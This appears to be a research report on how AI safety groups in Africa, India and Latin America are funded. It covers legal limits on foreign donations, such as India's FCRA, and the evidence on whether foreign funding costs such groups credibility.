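About three quarters of the $1.74 million went to Condor Camp and the ITAM programme. Condor Camp has shut down, as has the AI Futures Fellowship, which the ITAM grant probably paid for. Condor Camp's second grant was larger than its first, so a simple failure to attract donors doesn't explain its closure.

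### FTX and the groups without a donor

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million in less than a year. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Effective altruism organisers in Latin America cancelled outreach as a result.

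Money already received was also at risk, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover recent payments. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return about $26.8 million. A small group in Nairobi or São Paulo that had already spent its grant on stipends would have had no money left to return.

The field's funding has since become safer in one way, because Open Philanthropy's money doesn't depend on a cryptocurrency exchange. But the field still depends heavily on one grantmaker, and a change in its priorities could do much the same damage without any scandal. ORCG has already had a mild form of this problem, receiving money for AI but very little for the food and pandemic work that had given it access to policymakers in Argentina and Mexico.

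AI Safety South Africa is better off than most because it also has a government funder. Even so, its fellowship began with money for only six people, at about $20,500 each. Its organisers wanted 12 to 15, partly because fellows learn from one another. Ten took part, so the organisers must have found about $82,000 more or reduced the cost per person.

AI Safety East Africa had no donor, so its founders paid for everything themselves. Volunteers ran its first courses in 2025. More than 150 people applied, the group admitted 40, and 22 finished. On Manifund, the founders asked for between $500 and $5,000 and warned that the group could become inactive without the money. The full $5,000, less than a quarter of the cost of one fellow in Cape Town, would have paid for small research grants, workshops and the completion of student projects.

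Volunteers can run a good reading group on evenings and weekends, but policy work is harder to fit in. Kenya allowed two weeks for comments on its draft AI policy, and a volunteer with a full-time job would probably have missed that deadline, while a paid analyst could have dropped other work to meet it.

### India: getting permission to receive the money

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA) requires a nonprofit that accepts donations from abroad to have either a certificate, which lasts five years, or prior permission for one specified donor, amount, purpose and period. The Act bars organisations that produce or broadcast news or current affairs from taking foreign donations. Since 2020, it has also barred recipients from passing foreign donations on to other organisations.

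India's government tightened its rules on foreign funding in June 2026. Nonprofits must now choose their purposes from an official list and name the states where they will work (Sharma, 2026, *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding*). They must disclose their social media accounts and the original donor of any money that arrives through an intermediary. The government will normally refuse a group whose key officers include foreigners who are not of Indian origin. Its stated aims are transparency and the ability to trace each donation to its final use.

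According to *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (Sriram, 2026), an organisation applying for or renewing a certificate must also have spent at least 1 million rupees, somewhat over $10,000, in the previous two financial years. AI Safety East Africa would not meet this requirement if it were Indian, even with the largest grant it asked for.

Suppose an American foundation offers a young nonprofit in Delhi $117,000, the sum AI Safety South Africa received, to run a course and advise the IT ministry on its AI incident database. The nonprofit has not yet spent enough to qualify for a certificate, so it applies for prior permission. It then has to match its plans to the official list, which has 105 activities according to ICNL (2026), an American organisation that follows nonprofit law. The course should fit under education, but advising the ministry may not match any activity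 on the list.

Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) describes five headings (religious, cultural, economic, educational and social) and concludes that the list effectively excludes policy research and campaigning. This is a critic's interpretation, and officials could decide that a technical paper on AI testing counts as educational, but a nonprofit would be relying on their goodwill. ICNL adds that the ban on news and current affairs could also affect policy communications.

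If the nonprofit gets permission for Delhi only, it can't use the money for a hackathon in Bengaluru without further approval. It also can't give part of the grant to a student group in Hyderabad. Organisations that already have certificates must match their work to the list and declare their states by 21 June 2027, or they may lose their registration.

Indian donors can pay for policy work without FCRA permission. A group can also sell research or training to a foreign client, because the Act does not treat ordinary business fees as donations. Officials may, however, question a contract that looks like a disguised grant. Foreign programmes can also pay scholarships directly to Indian students.

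Public universities may have the easiest route to foreign funding. India exempts bodies created by statute from its foreign-funding rules if the national auditor must check their accounts. The exemption probably covers IIT Madras, which would let its AI centre, CeRAI, accept a foreign grant that a small nonprofit could not. This is another reason for a frontier-risk group to work with such a centre, though the university would control the money.

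### The Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR) is a well-known Delhi think tank, founded in 1973, whose scholars advised governments on subjects such as water, land and climate. It received roughly three quarters of its money from abroad. The home ministry suspended its certificate under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in February 2023 and cancelled it in January 2024.

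The ministry accused CPR of misusing foreign funds and of producing current affairs programmes. CPR denied wrongdoing. It said the ministry had treated policy reports on CPR's website as current affairs programming, and that this challenged the basic work of a research institution.

The suspension caused much of the harm to CPR before any final decision. A suspended organisation can't receive new foreign donations and needs approval to spend even a quarter of the foreign money it already has. CPR could still publish, hold meetings and raise money in India, but it could no longer pay most of its staff, and many left.

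The government could make the same argument against an AI safety group. A paper on how the government should respond to OpenAI's latest model, for example, would be both policy research and commentary on current events. CPR lost its certificate despite having a 50-year reputation and former senior officials on its board, and a two-year-old group would be in a much weaker position.

A bill introduced in March 2026 would make losing a certificate more serious. It would create an authority to manage and dispose of an organisation's foreign money, and assets bought with it, when its certificate ends, according to Sriram's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026). A laboratory that had bought $100,000 of computers with a foreign grant could lose them. The bill would also extend the restriction on news and current affairs work to any "person" who does it, but would cut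 the maximum prison term for breaking the Act from five years to one, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*.

Opposition parties say the bill targets minorities and nonprofits, which the government denies. The Pioneer's *Explained* (2026) reports that parliament sent the bill to a 31-member joint committee in August. The committee will probably report during the winter session, and the lower house will then debate the bill, according to The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026).

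### Kenya's rules for public benefit organisations

Kenya restricts foreign-funded policy work far less. Its Public Benefit Organisations Act, passed in 2013 and in force since May 2024, allows registered organisations to accept foreign donations, do research, advocate on matters of public interest and criticise the government. They must keep accounts and report to a regulator, and they can't campaign for a political party or candidate.

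ILINA could therefore use American money to comment on the draft AI policy, brief senators or publish a paper against the government's position. It could also study AI disinformation before the 2027 election, as long as it didn't support a candidate. The main legal risk is that the rules might change. In 2013, the government proposed limiting foreign money to 15% of an organisation's income, but parliament rejected this. A similar limit today would probably end ILINA's work in its present form.

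ILINA's exact legal position is unclear. When it raised money for stipends on Manifund, Abungu asked how to send the funds to BERI, ILINA's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations for a project and handles its accounts. BERI is American, so some of ILINA's money may never pass through a Kenyan organisation. This arrangement saves a small group a lot of administrative work but leaves Kenyan officials less to inspect.

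### Peru, Paraguay and El Salvador

Three Latin American countries have recently tightened control over nonprofits. None of the main groups is based in these countries, but all three are in the region ORCG covers.

| Country | Law | Main requirements | Main penalty or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 32301, April 2025 | Approval of foreign-funded projects by the state cooperation agency, APCI; no foreign aid money for legal action against the state | Fines of more than $700,000 |
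| Paraguay | Law 7363, November 2024 | Registration and detailed financial reports, for domestic as well as foreign money | Fines and suspension |
| El Salvador | Foreign Agents Law, May 2025 | Registration as a foreign agent; no activities that the state considers a threat to public order or stability | A 30% tax on foreign funds and fines of up to $250,000 |

In Peru, a group could probably use foreign money to train officials or suggest changes to the country's AI regulation, once APCI had approved the project. It could not use that money to sue a ministry over an unsafe AI system, or to help a patients' association do so. Needing approval also makes it hard to work quickly. If a ministry announced a two-week consultation, the group might still be waiting for approval when the consultation closed.

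Paraguay's law permits policy work and mainly adds paperwork. A university or a large charity already has accountants who can handle it, but three volunteers with a $5,000 grant might spend a good part of the money on bookkeeping or decide not to register an organisation.

El Salvador's tax would take $23,100 from a grant the size of Argentina's $77,000 scholarship programme, unless the government exempted it. The country's vague ban on threatening public order is probably worse for a policy group. A training course for engineers should be safe, but an official could choose to treat a report on police use of AI surveillance as a threat.

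ORCG could avoid some of these problems by working from abroad, for example by briefing a Peruvian ministry by video call and paying its own analyst in Spain, without a grant to a Peruvian organisation. But ORCG itself argues for a regional specialist on the grounds that officials listen to people they know and trust, and these laws make it harder to pay such people locally.

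## Whether foreign funding costs the groups credibility

People probably trust a group somewhat less once they learn that it has foreign funding. But there is no public record of an official in Africa, India or Latin America turning away an AI safety group because of its donors. The research on foreign funding and trust covers human rights organisations, other nonprofits and aid projects, not AI safety groups.

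Critics of foreign funding often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that donors set a group's agenda. To support this, a critic would need an example of a group that changed its work to get or keep a grant. The second is that officials or the public trust a group less because of its donors. The best evidence would be an experiment that varies only the funder, or an official who names the donors as a reason for distrust. The third is that governments use foreign money as a pretext to exclude groups they dislike for other reasons. Good evidence would be a government that punished its critics for taking foreign money but let its allies take it. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a group could choose its own agenda and still lose an official's trust because of its donors.

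### Whether donors set the agenda

ORCG is the clearest case of donors shaping what a group does. It found secure funding only for its AI work, so donors influenced its focus without having to change anyone's mind.

The two Cape Town organisations also fit the claim, since the hub with government funders has a broad agenda and the nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy works on advanced AI. But the donors may have picked organisations that already agreed with them.

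Some people have taken up frontier AI risk without a donor, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that groups work on the subject because donors pay them to. The founders of AI Safety East Africa paid for their own courses, and the volunteers in Delhi paid for their own mixer, though they may have learned about frontier risk from courses and articles that the same donors had funded elsewhere.

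Duck of Minerva's *Market Values* describes a slower process among human rights groups. Seeking funding made organisations more professional, which in time helped determine what counted as a human rights NGO. Something similar could happen in AI safety. Suppose one Kenyan researcher wants to study AI fraud in mobile payments and another wants to study gradual disempowerment, and a foreign donor funds only the second. Five years later, Kenya has an expert on gradual disempowerment and none on payment fraud, although neither researcher changed their view. An official could reasonably object to this outcome even if the donor never read a draft.

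### Surveys in India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria

The sociologist James Ron and his co-authors studied why human rights groups in poorer countries depend on foreign money and whether the public minds. Ron, Pandya and Crow (2016) interviewed 263 leaders and other informed people from 60 countries and surveyed 6,180 people in India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria. The Mexican survey was national. The others covered Mumbai, Lagos, Rabat and Casablanca, and nearby rural areas, according to openGlobalRights' *Data-driven optimism for global rights activists*.

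*Who Trusts Local Human Rights Organizations?* analyses the data from India, Mexico and Morocco together with a survey of 1,699 people in Colombia. People trusted local rights groups more if they knew more about human rights or were more sceptical of the state. The data did not strongly or consistently support the common belief that foreign funding affects trust.

Ron's team also asked more than 9,000 people in six countries how strongly they associated "human rights" with "promoting US interests". The average answer was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, according to openGlobalRights' *Human rights groups are secretly US agents. True or false?*. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.54 for local rights groups and 0.46 for the US government. The article concludes that few people believe rights groups work for Washington. That is a generous reading, because an average of 3.5 is just below the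 midpoint of 4, and many people could have answered 5 or 6.

According to the article, the accusation comes mainly from academics and political leaders. This is a problem for AI safety groups, because they have to persuade those people and have little need for the general public's support.

The public may also be indifferent because most people haven't heard of the groups and so can't hold their donors against them. *Local resources for local rights?* (Pandya and Ron, 2017) reports that only 13 of 1,680 people in the Mumbai survey could name a human rights organisation in India.

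### Experiments that name the funder

Experiments that tell people who funds a group find a larger effect. Freedom House's *How is Civil Society Perceived Locally?* (2024) showed people pairs of invented nonprofits that differed in funding, age, mission and recent activity, and asked which they trusted more. About 1,000 people took part in each of the three countries below. The figures show how much less likely participants were to choose a nonprofit with each kind of funder than one with community funding.

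| Country | Foreign government | Own government | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| South Africa | 28% | 17% | 15% |
| Colombia | 8–9% | 8–9% | – |

This does not necessarily contradict Ron's surveys. Ron's team asked about rights groups in general, so most people probably had no particular donor in mind, whereas Freedom House drew its respondents' attention to the donor. Close to 80% of its Brazilian respondents believed the nonprofits they had dealt with got their money from the community. If people normally assume the money is local, foreign funding will do little harm until someone points it out.

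The Freedom House results have several limits. The respondents were mobile phone users, mostly young and urban, and were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. They judged organisations that work on rights and poverty, and the study did not ask about foreign foundations, which are the main funders of the AI safety groups. The US government's aid agency paid for the study.

In an Israeli experiment reported in *Foreign Agents?*, Efrat and Yair (2024) gave 2,613 people a short text about nonprofits in Israel and varied the source of the nonprofits' money. Foreign funding raised negative views from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.23 standard deviations, which the researchers call relatively weak. For liberal groups, it made almost no difference whether the money came from European governments, the US government or private donors abroad. Foreign funding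 also did not increase support for legal restrictions on nonprofits.

A group's politics mattered much more than foreign funding. Right-wing respondents rated liberal groups at 0.65 and conservative ones at 0.47, a gap three times as large as the funding effect. Israel is outside the three regions and unusually polarised, so the exact numbers may not apply there. The comparison is still encouraging for AI safety groups, because their subject is not yet tied to any party in Kenya, India or Brazil, and it gives them good reason to avoid such ties.

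An accusation of foreign influence can also damage a group's credibility. Chow and Levin argue in *Muddying the Waters* that public charges of foreign meddling hurt protest movements. In their experiments in the United States and Canada, the effect was the same whether the accused country was Saudi Arabia, Norway or Russia, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Even environmentalists turned against climate protesters suspected of taking foreign money. AI safety groups hold fewer protests, but a company that opposed their proposals could easily make the same charge to a minister.

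The participants in all these experiments were ordinary people. The closest thing to evidence about officials is a client survey that the African Development Bank commissioned. *Preferred Partners?* (Anyiam-Osigwe, Dietrich and Zeitz, 2026) reports that government officials in the survey preferred the bank to other donors and thought it "understands the African way". A survey for the bank was likely to produce favourable answers, but it does suggest that officials care whether an organisation seems local.

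### The evidence on AI safety groups

No official, journalist or rival organisation in these countries is known to have publicly cited an AI safety group's funders as a reason to distrust it. Critics such as Kenya's technology envoy and Ravindran have objected to the groups' ideas instead. Some Kenyan specialists complained that the national AI strategy, which European money helped pay for, was too close to the EU's model, but the strategy was the government's own.

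The lack of public complaints about foreign funding is weak evidence that it hasn't hurt the groups' credibility. Most of the groups are small and new, and few officials have had a reason to look up their donors. An official who did distrust a group would probably ignore its emails rather than say so publicly.

The most direct argument that foreign funding costs the groups credibility concerns Latin America. American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly all the safety programmes there, so local institutions may avoid the field for fear of seeming to be part of someone else's project. This would help to explain why no university in the region has a permanent AI safety laboratory. The argument is plausible, and people who have tried to find a host institution are best placed to notice such wariness.

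But local universities have accepted foreign-funded programmes. The University of Buenos Aires hosts scholarships that Good Ventures pays for, and ITAM in Mexico City hosted a fellowship that Open Philanthropy probably funded. A university could still be wary of creating a professorship, which is a larger commitment than hosting a programme. But lack of money explains the missing laboratory just as well, since the region's science councils have no programme for AI safety. The argument would be much stronger if a university had turned down an offer to pay for a permanent post, but no such refusal is on record.

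Several governments have not objected to foreign money. Kenya's ministry let Britain finance the drafting of its AI policy. Argentina's disaster planners invited ORCG, a group apparently based in Spain, to contribute to a national plan. The Indian government chose the head of CeRAI to chair its AI guidelines committee despite the centre's grant from Google.

These examples are limited because the government stayed in charge in all of them. In Kenya, the ministry led the work and could ignore any British suggestion it disliked. A nonprofit that arrives uninvited, with an American foundation's money and a request for new duties on AI companies, is in a weaker position. Still, the examples show that officials don't reject foreign money on principle. They seem to care more about who controls the work and whether they already know the people doing it.

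The groups' critics often have foreign donors as well. Sunil Abraham, then head of the Centre for Internet & Society, said that organisations like his were mostly funded by foreign philanthropy, according to *Under Modi Government, Foreign Funding of NGOs Has Come Down*. That may be one reason why digital-rights organisations have not made an issue of the safety groups' donors, since they would soon face questions about their own. Their shared dependence on foreign money does not make either side's advice better, and a minister could use it to dismiss both.

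### Foreign money as a pretext

There is fairly strong evidence that India's government uses foreign funding as a pretext, although none of it involves AI. Under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, nearly 22,000 nonprofits have lost their licences to receive money from abroad, according to The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* (2026). That total is weak evidence by itself, because a licence can also lapse over late paperwork. Stronger evidence is The Caravan's finding that the losses fell most heavily on rights work, organisations run by minorities and prominent critics of the government. According to ICNL, the government says the licensing law ensures accountability and protects the national interest.

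The accusation that comes with the law could easily be made against an AI safety group. In a report leaked in 2014, India's Intelligence Bureau claimed that foreign NGOs were fuelling protests against development projects and slowing economic growth. The previous government, led by the rival Congress party, had commissioned the report, so the suspicion is not confined to one party. If a nonprofit in Delhi took American money and asked the government to delay an AI system until somebody had tested it, a hostile official could say, even without believing it, that Americans were paying Indians to slow down India's AI industry while American companies raced ahead.

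Leaders of Mumbai rights groups told Pandya and Ron that permits to receive foreign funding were harder to get for organisations that were small, had few contacts in the home ministry or tried to hold the state to account. A young AI safety group is small and has few such contacts. It can mostly avoid challenging the state if it tests chatbots, but not if it studies police surveillance.

In Ethiopia, a 2009 law barred groups working on human rights and other sensitive subjects from getting more than 10% of their money from abroad. By 2011, the number of registered human rights groups had fallen from 125 to 12 or 13, according to *A Human Rights Funding Tragedy Foretold* (Ron, 2025), though some may have changed their stated purpose instead of closing.

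A government can also harm a group without closing it. *Navigating Hostility* (Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss, 2025) found that Americans who were likely to donate became less willing to support nonprofits abroad after learning that the host government had criticised or restricted them. A professional grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving may be harder to deter, so the risk would be greater for a group that hoped to replace its funding with many small donations.

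### Publishing the donors

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its effect on trust is mixed. Chicago Booth, an American business school, describes a survey in which about 1,500 Americans read summaries of research findings, then trusted the findings about a third less after learning of a possible conflict of interest. But in an experiment in Mexico, people gave the most to an invented rights group when the description stressed its transparency, according to openGlobalRights' *Ordinary people will pay for rights. We asked them*.

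The two results are compatible if people like an organisation for opening its accounts but sometimes dislike what they find in them. The AI safety groups have little choice about disclosure in any case, because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published many of their grants, and an official can find those with one search. A group looks much better if it has already mentioned the money.

The groups vary in how much they disclose about their funding. AI4D names the Cape Town hub's funders but not the amounts, while AI Safety South Africa has published both. The Secure AI Futures Lab has no funder on public record, so it is the most likely of the three to face trouble if a journalist asks about its funding.

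On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 67% of the Asian and 58% of the African think tanks in its survey disclosed their funding sources, compared with 35% in North America. Latin America was also among the least transparent regions. Research to Action's *Building a brand* adds that think tanks in Peru now face questions about foreign and corporate donors, and that when some think tanks hide their funding, the others lose credibility too.

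A useful disclosure would fit on half a page attached to every submission to a ministry. It would list each donor, with the amount and purpose of the funding, and state whether any donor saw the text before the ministry did. The last item matters most because it directly addresses the worry about who sets the agenda.

### Mixed funders, universities and local boards

Adding a second foreign donor protects a group against the loss of the first, but it probably does little to increase trust in the group. AI Safety South Africa's second main funder is the British government, and foreign governments were the least trusted funders in Freedom House's South African results. British funding may help with officials who value the link to Britain's institute, but no study has tested that.

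A local co-funder looks more promising. Anyiam-Osigwe and colleagues told people in Nigeria and South Africa about a planned electricity project and varied who they said was paying for it. People trusted China or the European Union more when the African Development Bank shared the cost, but they also expected the project to be slightly worse. The study asked about electricity, so the result may not apply to research groups. If it does, a group that tests AI models would need to show that its work is good as well as that it has a local partner.

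In India, mixing foreign and domestic money also carries a legal risk. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, the proposed amendment to the foreign-funding law would cover even assets bought only partly with foreign money, so a laboratory could lose computers that were 90% Indian-funded. It would be safer to buy the equipment entirely with Indian money and use the foreign grant for salaries.

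University hosting has the best record in these cases, although nobody has tested it in an experiment. Ravindran's place at an engineering university evidently mattered more than Google's grant. Age may be part of the reason. Freedom House found that people in Brazil and South Africa were 18–20% less likely to choose an organisation founded one or five years ago than one founded 20 years ago. A new group can work inside an older institution, but it gives up some independence, since a university may prefer a broad research agenda to a narrow one about catastrophe.

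A local board could help with the agenda problem if its members have the right to refuse a grant or change the research plan. The group should publish the cases in which they did so. Eminent names alone help much less, and they did not stop the Centre for Policy Research from losing its certificate.

### Raising money at home

Domestic funding would address all three claims, but it is hard to raise. In the Mexican experiment, researchers gave people 50 pesos and invited them to donate some of it to a rights group. Almost 80% gave something, and the average gift was 21.6 pesos. That is encouraging, but people may give more freely when a researcher has just handed them the money. At about 19 pesos to the dollar, it would also take some 18,000 such gifts to pay for one fellow in Cape Town. Raising money door to door is probably harder for AI safety than for human rights.

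Ron's team discussed the results with 12 rights groups in Mexico City. openGlobalRights' *Reducing dependence on foreign aid* reports that one of them prepared a proposal to build up its local fundraising and planned to send it to a foreign donor. Local fundraising takes money to start, and a foreign grant that paid for a local fundraiser for two years could leave the group less dependent on foreign money afterwards.

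Companies have more to give, and since 2014 Indian law has required large ones to spend 2% of their average net income on social causes. A group would first have to check that AI testing qualifies. But Pandya and Ron think a rights group that takes corporate money could lose its natural supporters. In Mumbai, they predicted trust in rights groups of 0.64 among people with no trust in Indian business and 0.48 among those with complete trust in it. This correlation doesn't show what would happen if a rights group took a company's money.

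For an AI safety group, the more obvious danger is a conflict of interest. A technology company that sells AI has a reason to want weak tests, whereas a bank or payments company that buys AI has a reason to want good ones, because it bears the loss when an AI agent follows a thief's instructions. The Secure AI Futures Lab's work on India's public payment systems would give the lab something to offer a bank or payments company. The lab should still insist on the right to publish the results, including those that embarrass the company.
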